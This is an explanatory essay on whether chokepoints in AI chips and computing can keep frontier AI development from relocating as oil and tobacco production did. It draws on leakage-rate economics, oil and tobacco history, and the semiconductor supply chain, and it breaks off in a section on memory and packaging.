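# Can chip and computing bottlenecks stop frontier AI from relocating as oil and tobacco production did?

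## What would it mean for frontier AI to relocate?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building it. A small number of companies do that work, most of them American or Chinese, and several governments are debating whether to slow it, license it or forbid parts of it. Any such rule faces the problem of displacement. When one country turns against a profitable industry, production often continues in another country or under another owner, as has long happened with oil and tobacco.

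The claim under test is that frontier AI would not relocate as oil and tobacco production did, because its inputs come from too few places. Dozens of countries pump oil and more than a hundred grow tobacco. Frontier AI chips depend on a supply chain with several chokepoints, steps that few suppliers can perform and that nobody can soon replace. A few states acting together could therefore, in principle, keep the industry from moving. Gretzinger writes in *The Compute Bloc* that geology scattered oil across many countries, whereas a supply chain determines who has compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. The historian Chris Miller, whose book *Chip War* (2022) popularized the idea, says in William Blair's interview *Are Microchips the New Oil* that Saudi Arabia produces 10 to 15 percent of the world's oil, while Taiwan produces 90 percent of the most advanced chips. The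 comparison is lopsided because it sets a share of all crude against a share of only the top grade of chip, but frontier AI needs that grade, so these are the relevant figures here.

Companies can also use the threat of relocation to resist regulation, even if they never move. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight. According to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, AI companies have already tried to use relocation as leverage against regulation. If chip and computing bottlenecks do prevent relocation, that threat is mostly empty. If they don't, a country that restricts its own companies may lose the industry to a more permissive country and still live with the risks.

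### Exit, replacement and copying

Displacement can happen by three routes, and a measure that closes one of them may leave the others open.

Exit means that the same company moves. In 2014 Philip Morris closed its cigarette factory in Melbourne and began to supply Australian smokers from South Korea, saying that Australian regulation had made the factory lose its export business. The AI example is Manus, a Beijing startup that became known in early 2025 for its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Manus moved its office to Singapore in July 2025, and in December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus and shut down the startup's operations in China (Fortune, 2026). By then, Manus had moved its headquarters, legal entity and core team (Zhang, 2026).

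All of this took about half a year, but Manus had no large data centers to move because it had built its agent on other companies' models. According to Redwood Research, a frontier developer that wanted full independence from the United States would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. Chinese authorities also kept power over Manus after it moved. They reviewed the sale on the ground that the startup still relied on Chinese talent and technology, and then blocked it. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Manus had cancelled the deal and was returning to independent operations.

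Replacement happens when the original producer stops or withdraws and another fills the gap. In March 2025, for example, Shell completed the sale of its onshore oil business in the Niger Delta to Renaissance, a group of mostly Nigerian companies, and the wells kept producing. Replacement can also happen without a sale, when rivals elsewhere pump more. The leakage rate is economists' term for the share of a production cut that other producers make up.

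AI had its own case in February 2026, when the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute with the Pentagon over the terms on which the military could use its Claude models. The designation stripped Anthropic of its military contracts and required defense contractors to stop using its models. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its own models for classified systems (Kahn, 2026). Whether OpenAI is a less careful supplier is disputed. OpenAI maintains that its contract has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI work (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*). One judge found that the Pentagon had acted illegally against Anthropic over its criticism of AI use, but in a separate case a federal court held that the Pentagon may apply the label, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court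 Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

In this case, a customer moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI already had the models and data centers, and it bought its chips from much the same supply chain as Anthropic. Chokepoints do nothing to stop one company from replacing another when both are already at the frontier and in the same country. They could matter only where the new supplier still has to acquire the means of production.

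Copying can move the model itself, or the know-how behind it, across a border. A trained model consists of model weights, a very large set of numbers in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable chips. By contrast, only one buyer can use a given barrel of oil or bale of tobacco leaf, and the seller no longer has it after the sale. The closest equivalent in either industry is perhaps tobacco seed, which a grower can carry abroad in a pocket. But each new crop still takes land, labor and a season, whereas a copied model arrives finished and the original owner keeps it too.

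Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call this the "copy problem" in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Secrecy is only a partial defense, since hackers or insiders could steal weights that a company never released. Attempts to restrict algorithms can also fail, as when the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s. Know-how can also spread without any laboratory relocating, because employees take it with them when they leave. A commenter on LessWrong, discussing *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, gives the example of Mistral, a French AI company whose founders and many of whose staff came from Meta and Google DeepMind.

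### What it takes to build and run a frontier model

CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* sets out a common summary of AI's technical inputs as data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods, written as code, that determine the model's structure and how it learns. Compute does the processing. People with scarce expertise have to combine these inputs, and their expertise sometimes matters more than any of the three. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as earlier work had used. CSET notes that data is the input people most often compare to oil, but the comparison is misleading on the question of relocation because data, unlike oil, is easy to copy.

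Computing at this scale is a heavy industry. Developers connect thousands of specialized chips in buildings that can cover several football fields, with their own cooling and power supply, at a cost of up to several billion dollars. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Eight H100s draw 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, roughly as much as tens of thousands of American households use. A cluster that size was large in early 2024, but a frontier company that wanted to leave the United States now would have to take millions of chips with it, according to Redwood Research.

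Power is therefore a separate input, and many countries can offer it. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that data centers will move to wherever chips and electricity together cost least. It calculates that a chip a quarter as efficient as the best is still worth running if electricity costs less than a quarter as much. This is correct for the electricity bill, but it leaves out the price of the chips, which for present AI hardware is much larger than the price of the power they consume. Cheap electricity therefore only partly makes up for less efficient chips.

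How much compute a project needs depends on whether it trains a model or runs one. In training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions on enormous amounts of data. This takes more compute than any other part of development. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 on, and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Over the same period, the computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which compounds to less than a hundredfold. Developers made up nearly all of the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer. They had good reason to, since researchers have found that a model's error falls predictably as compute rises, in relationships known as scaling laws.

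Running a finished model, which specialists call inference, takes far less computing power per use than training one, and a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. Yet most AI compute goes to inference because millions of people use the models at once. Amazon's cloud business put the share at 90 percent of its workload. A company that exits, or a newcomer seeking to replace a frontier developer, must have enough chips to train the next model. Someone who has copied a model needs only enough to run it, though serving millions of users still takes a great many.

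### The case for control through compute

The idea that a few states could stop AI from relocating dates, in its present form, to a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. They credit Tim Hwang with an early version in 2018, and governments were already restricting chip exports before they wrote. They added a general argument, based on four properties of compute, for governing it rather than AI's other inputs.

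Compute is detectable, because large data centers are easy to spot and use a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and a chip can't do a second job while it is busy with the first. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory. Its supply chain is also concentrated, because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. The paper rates the other inputs and the finished model on the same four properties.

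| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and the researchers qualify them. An operator might hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and finding one does not reveal what its chips are computing. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their own summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion of the paper's motives healthy, given that several of the nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI. They also concede that the compute needed for any fixed level of ability keeps falling, but reply that control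 can still reach the most capable models as long as extra compute increases capability. Their argument therefore applies to whichever models are currently at the frontier, and much less to a model that was there two years ago.

This argument also falls short of the claim about displacement because oil, too, is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Tankers show up on satellite images, sellers can refuse buyers, and traders measure oil in barrels. Those three properties distinguish compute from data, algorithms and talent, but not from oil or tobacco. Only the concentration of its supply chain sets compute apart from them, so the contrast between the industries has to rest on concentration. Sastry and colleagues prefer an analogy with uranium. They also allow that concentration could change over time, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that the period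 in which it makes control practicable is already narrowing.

### Three tests of a chokepoint

Concentration blocks displacement only under certain conditions, which give three tests to put to any input.

The first is how few suppliers there are and how many governments they fall under. One willing seller can be enough to defeat an embargo. When Arab producers cut off oil to the United States and the Netherlands in 1973, the oil companies rerouted supplies from elsewhere, and both countries kept importing oil.

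The second test is how long it would take to develop a substitute. ASML's machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon, took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Gretzinger estimates that building an independent chip industry from nothing would take a decade. Such estimates can mislead, because a substitute does not have to be as good as the original. Sastry and colleagues note an argument that other methods could produce high-end chips without those machines, though far less efficiently. A buyer with enough money and a strong enough motive may accept the inefficiency. The delay also has to be long enough for the controlling states to do what they intend with it. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely, which is about as long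 as the concentration itself may last.

The third test is whether the holders agree to withhold supply. The four properties don't bear on this, because a holder able to refuse a customer may not want to. The American chip controls of October 2022 aimed to slow China and left American developers free to buy as many chips as they could afford. In a talk reported by Carnegie Mellon University, Miller contended that political leaders are reshaping the chip industry to suit their national interests. A government with that motive may well refuse chips to a competitor. But to stop frontier AI from moving to a less careful company at home, or to a friendly country that wants the investment, the government would have to refuse customers it has strong commercial reasons to serve.

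## Why could oil and tobacco production move when one country turned against it?

Oil and tobacco fail the first two tests of a chokepoint. Producers already work under dozens of governments, and a newcomer can start growing tobacco within a season or producing oil within several years. When one country gives up production, the world price rises a little, which makes it profitable for others to produce more. How much of the cut they replace depends on how readily they can expand and how readily buyers can use less. Economists have estimated this fairly well for oil but hardly at all for tobacco.

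### Who produces, and what a newcomer needs

*Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, a study of oil taxes by Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, uses data on 84 oil-producing countries, but production is more concentrated than that number suggests. The world produced 100.6 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The United States produced 20.9 percent of that, Saudi Arabia 11.3 percent and Russia 10.7 percent, and the ten largest producers together accounted for about 74 percent. Even so, a pact among the top three to withhold supply would cover only 43 percent of world output, and the members of OPEC, the exporters' cartel, together produce only 34 percent.

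A new oil producer needs reserves, drilling rigs and a lot of capital, but foreign companies will usually supply the rigs and capital. ExxonMobil found oil off Guyana in 2015. The country pumped about 1,000 barrels a day in 2019 and 716,000 in 2025, more than the United Kingdom. The early stages alone can take years. Ahlvik and colleagues cite one study with average lags of 1.2 to 5.4 years between a seismic survey and the first exploratory well, and another with a lag of 1.6 years between an American license and exploratory drilling.

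Denmark, by contrast, has curbed new exploration licenses and, with Costa Rica, launched an alliance of governments that pledge to stop issuing them. Danish output fell from 158,000 barrels a day in 2015 to 72,000 in 2025, and Guyana alone added more than eight times what Denmark lost. The two changes are largely unrelated, since Denmark's fields were aging anyway and Guyana would have drilled regardless. But the comparison shows how small one country's withdrawal can be beside the growth of a single new producer.

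Tobacco is even easier to start producing. Farmers grow it in more than 120 countries. China harvests over a third of the world's leaf, mostly for its own state monopoly, and India and Brazil together harvest roughly a quarter. A new grower needs seed, a few acres, a lot of hand labor and somewhere to cure the leaf. Flue-cured tobacco dries in a heated barn in about a week, while burley hangs in an open shed for several weeks. Leaf merchants often supply seed, fertilizer and credit against the coming crop, so a farmer with almost no capital can go from seedbed to sale in under a year.

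### The leakage rate

The leakage rate follows from supply and demand. Suppose a country withdraws a small quantity, C barrels a day. Let W be world consumption and R the output of all the other producers. When the price rises by 1 percent, the other producers raise output by η (eta) percent and consumers cut back by δ (delta) percent. These two percentages are called elasticities.

If the price rises by a fraction p, other producers add ηRp barrels and consumers give up δWp barrels. The market balances again once the two together fill the gap:

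C = ηRp + δWp

Solving for the price gives p = C / (ηR + δW). The leakage rate L is the part that producers fill, ηRp, divided by C:

L = ηR / (ηR + δW)

If a country produces a tenth of world output, so that R = 0.9W, and both elasticities are 0.3, then L = 0.27 / 0.57, or about 47 percent. Other producers replace nearly half the cut, and consumption falls by the rest.

Now suppose the other producers can barely expand because new capacity takes many years to build, so η is only 0.02. L falls to 0.018 / 0.318, or about 6 percent. Almost none of the production moves, even though the country's size and consumers' behavior are unchanged. This is why the second test of a chokepoint is how long a substitute takes.

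The low leakage figure also depends on buyers. If consumers respond as little to price as producers do, with both elasticities at 0.02, leakage goes back to 47 percent, though the price changes.

| Other producers' supply elasticity (η) | Size of demand elasticity (δ) | Leakage rate | Price rise from a cut of 1% of world consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 47% | 1.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 6% | 3.1% |
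| 0.02 | 0.02 | 47% | 26% |

So slow-to-build capacity limits leakage only when buyers can give up the product more easily than rivals can make more of it. If rivals can't expand at all, leakage is zero whatever buyers do. But if rivals can expand even slightly, buyers who will pay almost any price, as some AI developers may for chips, will push prices up until rivals produce as much as they can.

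### Estimates for oil

Nobody can observe leakage directly. If a well in New Mexico closes and producers elsewhere pump half a barrel more for each barrel lost, no statistic links the increase to the closure. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, therefore estimated leakage from published elasticities. Their formula is essentially the same, except that it averages the supply response over all producers, including the country that cuts.

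They took 21 estimates of how demand responds to the oil price and halved those for gasoline, because crude makes up only about half its retail cost. The average was −0.33. There is less research on supply, and they found only nine usable estimates, which averaged 0.42. Those two averages give a leakage rate of 56 percent. When they drew pairs of estimates at random 10,000 times, the mean leakage rate was about 57 percent.

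Prest and colleagues reject the claim, made by some advocates of American drilling, that leakage is 100 percent and leaving a barrel in the ground therefore achieves nothing. They argue that leakage that high would require consumers who ignore the price completely or producers who could supply any amount at the existing price, and that neither is plausible. In a classic model by the economist Harold Hotelling, by contrast, long-run leakage is zero because owners eventually extract every barrel, so a higher price changes only when they pump. The model has weak empirical support, and it does not allow for cheap alternatives that would leave some oil in the ground permanently.

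Ahlvik and colleagues took a different approach to studying supply in a manuscript for the *Review of Economic Studies*. They collected 84 changes in oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019, 54 of them increases and 30 cuts, averaging about 5 percentage points. They combined these with company-level records of exploration, production and discoveries from the consultancy Rystad Energy, which cover 98 percent of world output. They then compared a company's activity in a country before and after a tax change with the same company's activity elsewhere over the same years. A shift in the oil price or in the company's finances affects both places, so the difference isolates the effect of the tax.

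A tax increase of one percentage point reduced spending on exploration by 2.6 percent on average, and the amount of oil discovered by about 4.3 percent. Output from existing conventional fields didn't change, because companies keep pumping from wells they have already paid for. Output from shale and other unconventional fields did respond, since their owners must keep drilling to maintain it, though the sample of these fields was small.

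The study also tested whether companies move their rigs to escape a tax. If they did, a company's exploration in one country should rise when its taxes rise in others. The researchers found no detectable effect of this kind, even among the larger multinationals, though the test was too imprecise to settle much for small companies. Exit therefore seems to play a minor role in oil. Production moves mainly by replacement, because a cut raises the world price and makes it more profitable to develop fields elsewhere.

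One simulation applied a permanent surcharge of 20 percentage points to oil production in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that pumped 30 percent of the world's oil in 2019. From 2020 to 2100, producers outside the OECD offset 47 to 73 percent of the resulting cut in OECD production. The lower figure assumes that demand is fairly responsive to price (an elasticity of −0.5), and the higher figure assumes it is less responsive (−0.2).

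The timing of leakage matters more here than its average. In the first five years leakage is only 16 to 37 percent, partly because OECD countries own most of the unconventional fields that could respond quickly. It rises to 41 to 70 percent by 2050 and 58 to 82 percent by 2100, as the higher price leads companies to explore and develop new fields elsewhere. So even in oil, when a coalition with less than a third of output cuts production, most of the cut holds for several years.

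These percentages come from a model, and nobody has yet tried such a policy. The model assumes that demand stays flat for eighty years and that companies react to today's price without looking ahead. It also leaves out any strategic response by OPEC. The result is close to that of Prest and colleagues, but the two are not fully independent, because Ahlvik and colleagues took their range of demand elasticities from earlier work by Prest. The tax reforms do add independent evidence on supply. Both studies suggest that other producers eventually replace roughly half or more of the production a group of countries gives up, but not all of it.

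### Where the formula stops working

The formula is meant for small cuts, because an elasticity describes behavior near the current price. A producer who can add 1 percent to output may be unable to add 15 percent. The 2026 war with Iran tested how the market responds to a much larger cut. From late February, the war effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, and by May Gulf producers had halted more than 14 million barrels a day of production. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialized countries, considered it the largest supply crisis in the history of oil, according to Gulf Today's *Global oil supply to plunge below demand this year due to war* (2026).

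IEA figures allow a rough estimate of the leakage rate. Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA* reports that in April, output from the affected Gulf countries was 14.4 million barrels a day below its prewar level, while world supply had dropped by 12.8 million. Producers elsewhere had made up the other 1.6 million, or about 11 percent of the lost Gulf output. By July, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026), the Gulf still had 8.3 million barrels a day shut in and world supply was 6.3 million below its level of a year earlier, so about a quarter had been replaced. The comparison is crude, since output outside the Gulf would have changed somewhat without a war. But the replaced share was far below 47 percent, and it rose over the months, as one would expect. Much of the world's spare capacity was also in the Gulf states, behind the same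 strait.

Lower consumption and stockpiles covered the rest. The IEA put oil demand in the second quarter at 4.9 million barrels a day below the previous year, and importing countries drew down their inventories at a record pace. The formula omits inventories, so it assumes that oil consumption equals production, which is true over years but not over months.

Leakage is also harder to estimate when a cartel is involved. A competitive producer takes the price as given and expands until the next barrel is no longer profitable. A cartel considers how its output will affect the price, so no fixed elasticity describes its supply. It may hold back to keep the price high, or produce more to replace a rival's lost output. *Supply-side climate policy in Norway*, by Holtsmark, reviews a 2017 study by Fæhn and colleagues that treats OPEC as a strategic, profit-maximizing producer. In that study, cutting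 Norwegian oil by enough to remove one ton of carbon dioxide lowers world emissions by only 0.353 tons, a leakage rate of about 65 percent. The simple formula, with the study's elasticities of 0.5 for both demand and non-OPEC supply, would give a leakage rate of about 50 percent. Some of the difference arises because the model also counts emissions from extraction and from switching to gas and coal.

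The formula compares output before and after a cut, so it doesn't account for growing demand. In a market that expands every year, rivals are building capacity anyway, and a country's withdrawal mostly changes who gets the next round of investment. World output can then rise every year even if the policy keeps it below what it would otherwise have been. The same caution applies to AI, where developers' use of compute has grown far faster than oil consumption ever did.

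A country can also reduce leakage by cutting its own consumption. Prest (2022), in *Partners, Not Rivals*, shows that if governments reduce supply and demand by the same number of barrels, the two effects on the world price cancel, so producers abroad have no higher price to respond to and leakage can disappear. By the same logic, a country that closed its AI laboratories but kept buying AI services from abroad would help fund the laboratories that replaced them.

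### Tobacco leaf after the American and European decline

American farmers harvested about 800,000 tonnes of tobacco in 1997 and about 200,000 in 2022. The European Union's crop shrank from nearly 400,000 tonnes in the early 1990s to about 140,000 in 2018. World output, however, was near 7 million tonnes in both 2000 and 2010, and only later fell to around 6 million. Between 2012 and 2018, the world harvest fell by about 14 percent while Africa's rose by about a tenth.

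Part of this was surely displacement, but it's harder to say how much, or what role hostility to tobacco played. Neither the United States nor the European Union banned the crop. In 2004 Congress abolished quotas and price supports that dated from the 1930s, and it paid farmers for giving up their quotas. In the same decade, the European Union stopped tying subsidies to the amount of leaf a farmer grew. The American supports had kept domestic leaf expensive, so buyers had been turning to Brazil well before 2004.

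The totals also don't give a leakage rate, because no one can separate the effect of American policy from the other changes behind them. Smoking fell in the same countries that grew less tobacco, which is close to Prest's case of supply and demand falling together, and manufacturers learned to put less leaf in each cigarette. China's state monopoly plans the world's largest harvest, and in some years has changed it by more than the entire American crop.

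Zimbabwe is a cleaner case because the cut was sudden and had little to do with demand. From 2000 the government seized most of the country's large commercial farms, and the tobacco harvest fell from more than 230,000 tonnes that year to under 50,000 in 2008. Leaf merchants bought more from Brazil and from Zimbabwe's neighbors, while some of the dispossessed farmers started again in Zambia, Mozambique and Nigeria. Production in Zimbabwe recovered when the same merchants, joined by Chinese buyers, financed tens of thousands of smallholders on the redistributed land. By 2018 the harvest had passed 250,000 tonnes.

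The merchants' role complicates the argument that concentration keeps production in place. A handful of companies buy most of the tobacco leaf that crosses borders, and a few manufacturers make most of the world's cigarettes outside China. This concentration made production easier to move, because the same buyer could bring seed, credit and a guaranteed market to a new country. The merchants also failed the third test of a chokepoint, because they had no reason to withhold supply.

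### How seven companies lost control of oil

Before 1973 the oil industry was also concentrated. Seven Western companies, the "Seven Sisters", dominated the international oil trade, as well as refining and marketing in Europe and North America. The Energy Institute lists them as the companies later known as BP, Shell, Exxon, Mobil and Chevron, together with Gulf Oil and Texaco. They held concessions to produce oil in the main exporting countries and made long-term price arrangements with their governments.

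For a time, the large oil companies' control of shipping and sales worked as a chokepoint. When Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, the British company that had run it threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and the other large companies stayed away. Iran had the wells but few tankers and almost no customers, and its exports nearly stopped. The companies replaced the lost oil by pumping more in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq. Iranian oil returned to the market in quantity only after a coup backed by the United States and Britain removed the government in 1953.

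Twenty years later the companies could not have done it again. Smaller firms such as Italy's ENI and the American company Occidental had entered the business and offered exporting governments better terms, and the Soviet Union was selling oil to Western Europe. Occidental had little oil outside Libya, so in 1970 Libya's new rulers ordered it to cut production until it accepted a higher price and higher taxes. Occidental gave in, the larger companies soon followed, and other governments demanded the same.

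In October 1973 OPEC, whose members then supplied half the world's oil, began to set prices itself. Member governments also took ownership of production. Iraq nationalized its main concession in 1972, Kuwait and Venezuela took over theirs in the middle of the decade, and by 1980 Saudi Arabia had bought out the American partners in Aramco. The governments kept many of the same engineers and hired contractors for work their new national companies could not yet do.

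The oil companies' power rested on skills, ships and access to customers, all of which others could acquire in about two decades. The oil itself was in countries whose governments wanted a larger share. Control of chipmaking would erode in the same way only if outsiders could obtain the equivalent skills and machines, which is much harder.

OPEC's own hold then weakened for the reasons the leakage formula suggests. By 1980 crude cost ten times as much, after inflation, as it had at the start of the 1970s. At that price, oil from Alaska and the North Sea was well worth producing, and consumers found ways to use less. According to the Energy Institute, world oil consumption took ten years to return to its 1979 level. OPEC's share of output has fallen from half to about a third. Producers and consumers could do little about the 1973 embargo in its first few months, but they had much more room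 to respond over ten years.

Oil still has chokepoints in shipping and refining. The most obvious is the Strait of Hormuz, and in 2026 exporters found ways to work around the disruption there. The Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026) reports that by November Gulf producers were exporting about 13 million barrels of crude a day, some 80 percent of the prewar level. Two-thirds of it went through the strait under American protection, on tankers that crossed at night with their location systems switched off, and pipelines carried the rest. Analysts consider the arrangement too expensive and dangerous to last, and 26 seafarers had died since the war began. Closing a strait can delay oil that has already been pumped, which does everyone great harm, but it can't stop companies from drilling elsewhere, such as off Guyana.

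Refining is more concentrated than pumping, but it has moved too. China has the largest share of world capacity, and the United States is second with 17.5 percent. European refineries processed 15 million barrels a day in 1998 and 11.8 million in 2025. The Energy Institute links the decline to high carbon costs and policy pressure, and owners have permanently closed much of the capacity. Europe still burns more diesel than it makes and imports the difference, increasingly from more distant suppliers since the sanctions on Russia. India has become a net exporter of diesel and gasoline, made largely from imported crude.

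## Which steps in making AI chips can only a few companies perform?

Every AI chip has to go through all the steps of production, so one step can't replace another the way a barrel of oil from Guyana can replace one from Denmark. One Dutch company builds the most advanced lithography machines, one Taiwanese company does nearly all the fabrication and most of the packaging, and three companies make the memory. More companies can design chips and assemble servers.

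Nvidia's B300, which reached customers in 2025, combines two large processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) with eight stacks of memory beside them in one package.

### Design and design software

Nvidia, in California, designs its chips and pays others to make them. Its engineers decide how the chip will divide up its arithmetic, then turn that plan into a layout of about 208 billion transistors. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, the leading designers employ tens of thousands of people, and a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer to design.

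By late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips, and those chips provided more than 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia is not a chokepoint, though, because Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips, and Google trains its models on its own chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google develop its chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s. Google took only about 15 months to design its first AI chip, though it was far simpler and could run models but not train them. So a rich company can enter chip design within a few years, but it still needs someone to manufacture its chips.

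It also needs design software, since nobody can place 208 billion transistors by hand. The software arranges and wires them, then simulates the circuit to check that it will work. Three companies hold about three-quarters of the market: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but run largely from the United States. Someone could copy the programs, just as they could copy model weights, but the copies would go out of date as factories changed their processes. A new vendor would probably need about a decade to match the three companies' software for the most advanced chips.

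### How an EUV machine works

Lithography uses light to print the circuit pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Optics shrink the image on the way, and shorter wavelengths print finer detail. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, or billionths of a meter, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. TSMC needs EUV for the finest layers of a chip like the B300 and uses DUV for many of the others.

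The machine makes this light by blowing up drops of tin, because no lamp or laser can produce it directly. According to ASML, a generator shoots molten droplets into a vacuum at 70 meters per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse vaporizes it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The latest commercial machines do this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

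Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Carl Zeiss builds each mirror from many thin layers, sometimes 100 or more, because a single layer would reflect only about 1 percent of the light, as Winston explains. According to ASML's *lenses and mirrors*, the mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest mountain would be one millimeter tall. Each mirror still loses about 30 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections.

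The source therefore has to be very bright. The source in ASML's 2010 machine delivered one watt, which was enough for experiments but far too little for a factory. ASML reached 250 watts in 2018, which let a machine print 125 wafers an hour.

### Why only ASML sells one

EUV took so long to develop that few companies could have paid for it. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's account of the project, Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan in the mid-1980s, and ASML began its own program in 1997. ASML shipped prototypes in 2006, but the first product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, did not come out until 2019. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's program, had predicted volume production in 2006.

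In 2012 three of ASML's customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, bought stakes in the company and agreed to help fund its delayed EUV research for five years. They then had little reason to fund the same work at a rival, and ASML's Japanese competitors, Canon and Nikon, never brought an EUV machine to market.

ASML also has exclusive arrangements with the suppliers whose parts are hardest to make. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to TRUMPF, the German company that makes its laser, and the optical system alone has over 35,000, according to TrendForce. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says that Zeiss makes the EUV optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego company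 that developed the light source.

ASML has 5,100 suppliers across all its products, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and about 80 percent of its materials come from outside the company. The Dutch company's monopoly depends on a German company that also has a monopoly. A rival would therefore also have to find or create substitutes for many of these suppliers.

The remaining obstacle is know-how that nobody has fully written down. Engineers learn to run EUV machines by working on them inside chip factories, where a fault might come from the light source, the chemicals or some other step. AI Futures Project quotes the TSMC director responsible for EUV describing ASML and TSMC as "one team". ASML acknowledges that EUV systems still rely heavily on human expertise, although it also uses AI to diagnose faults. People who leave can take some of this knowledge with them, but a competitor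 would need many such people and a chipmaker willing to test inferior machines on its production line.

AI Futures Project counts 23 years from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 to TSMC's production of 5-nanometer chips in 2020. ("5-nanometer" refers to a manufacturing generation and no longer to the size of any part.) A follower could go faster because it would know, for example, to use tin instead of xenon, which ASML tried first. A later section discusses how far China can shorten the wait. ASML also has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of the older DUV technology.

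### Fabrication

Besides lithography, the factory, or fab, deposits thin films, etches them away and changes the silicon's electrical properties, over many hundreds of steps. Most of the machines for this work come from a few American and Japanese companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes the B300's processor dies, and a wafer spends roughly three months in the fab.

TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures understate TSMC's lead in AI chips because they include simple chips that many companies can make. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whether Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designs them.

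Samsung and Intel can also make such chips, since they have EUV machines and advanced fabs. But they have struggled to match TSMC's yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A customer switching from TSMC would also have to adapt its design, because each design is specific to one company's process, and this can take a year or more.

TSMC announced its first advanced fab in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. ExxonMobil took about as long to start pumping oil off Guyana after discovering it. But dozens of companies know how to develop an oil field, while only three have shown that they can run a fab this advanced. A newcomer would take longer than TSMC did in Arizona. Japan's Rapidus, founded in 2022 with government money and a process licensed from IBM, planned to reach mass production in 2027.

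TSMC is also building in Japan and Germany, which shows that production can be concentrated in one company without staying in one country. The tobacco merchants moved leaf production in much the same way. But a country that wants to host frontier AI doesn't need its own fab as long as TSMC is free to sell it chips.

### Memory, packaging and server assembly

A processor can work only as fast as data reaches it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies, joined by thousands of vertical connections and placed beside the processor. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, about twice the amount in Nvidia's H200 from the year before.

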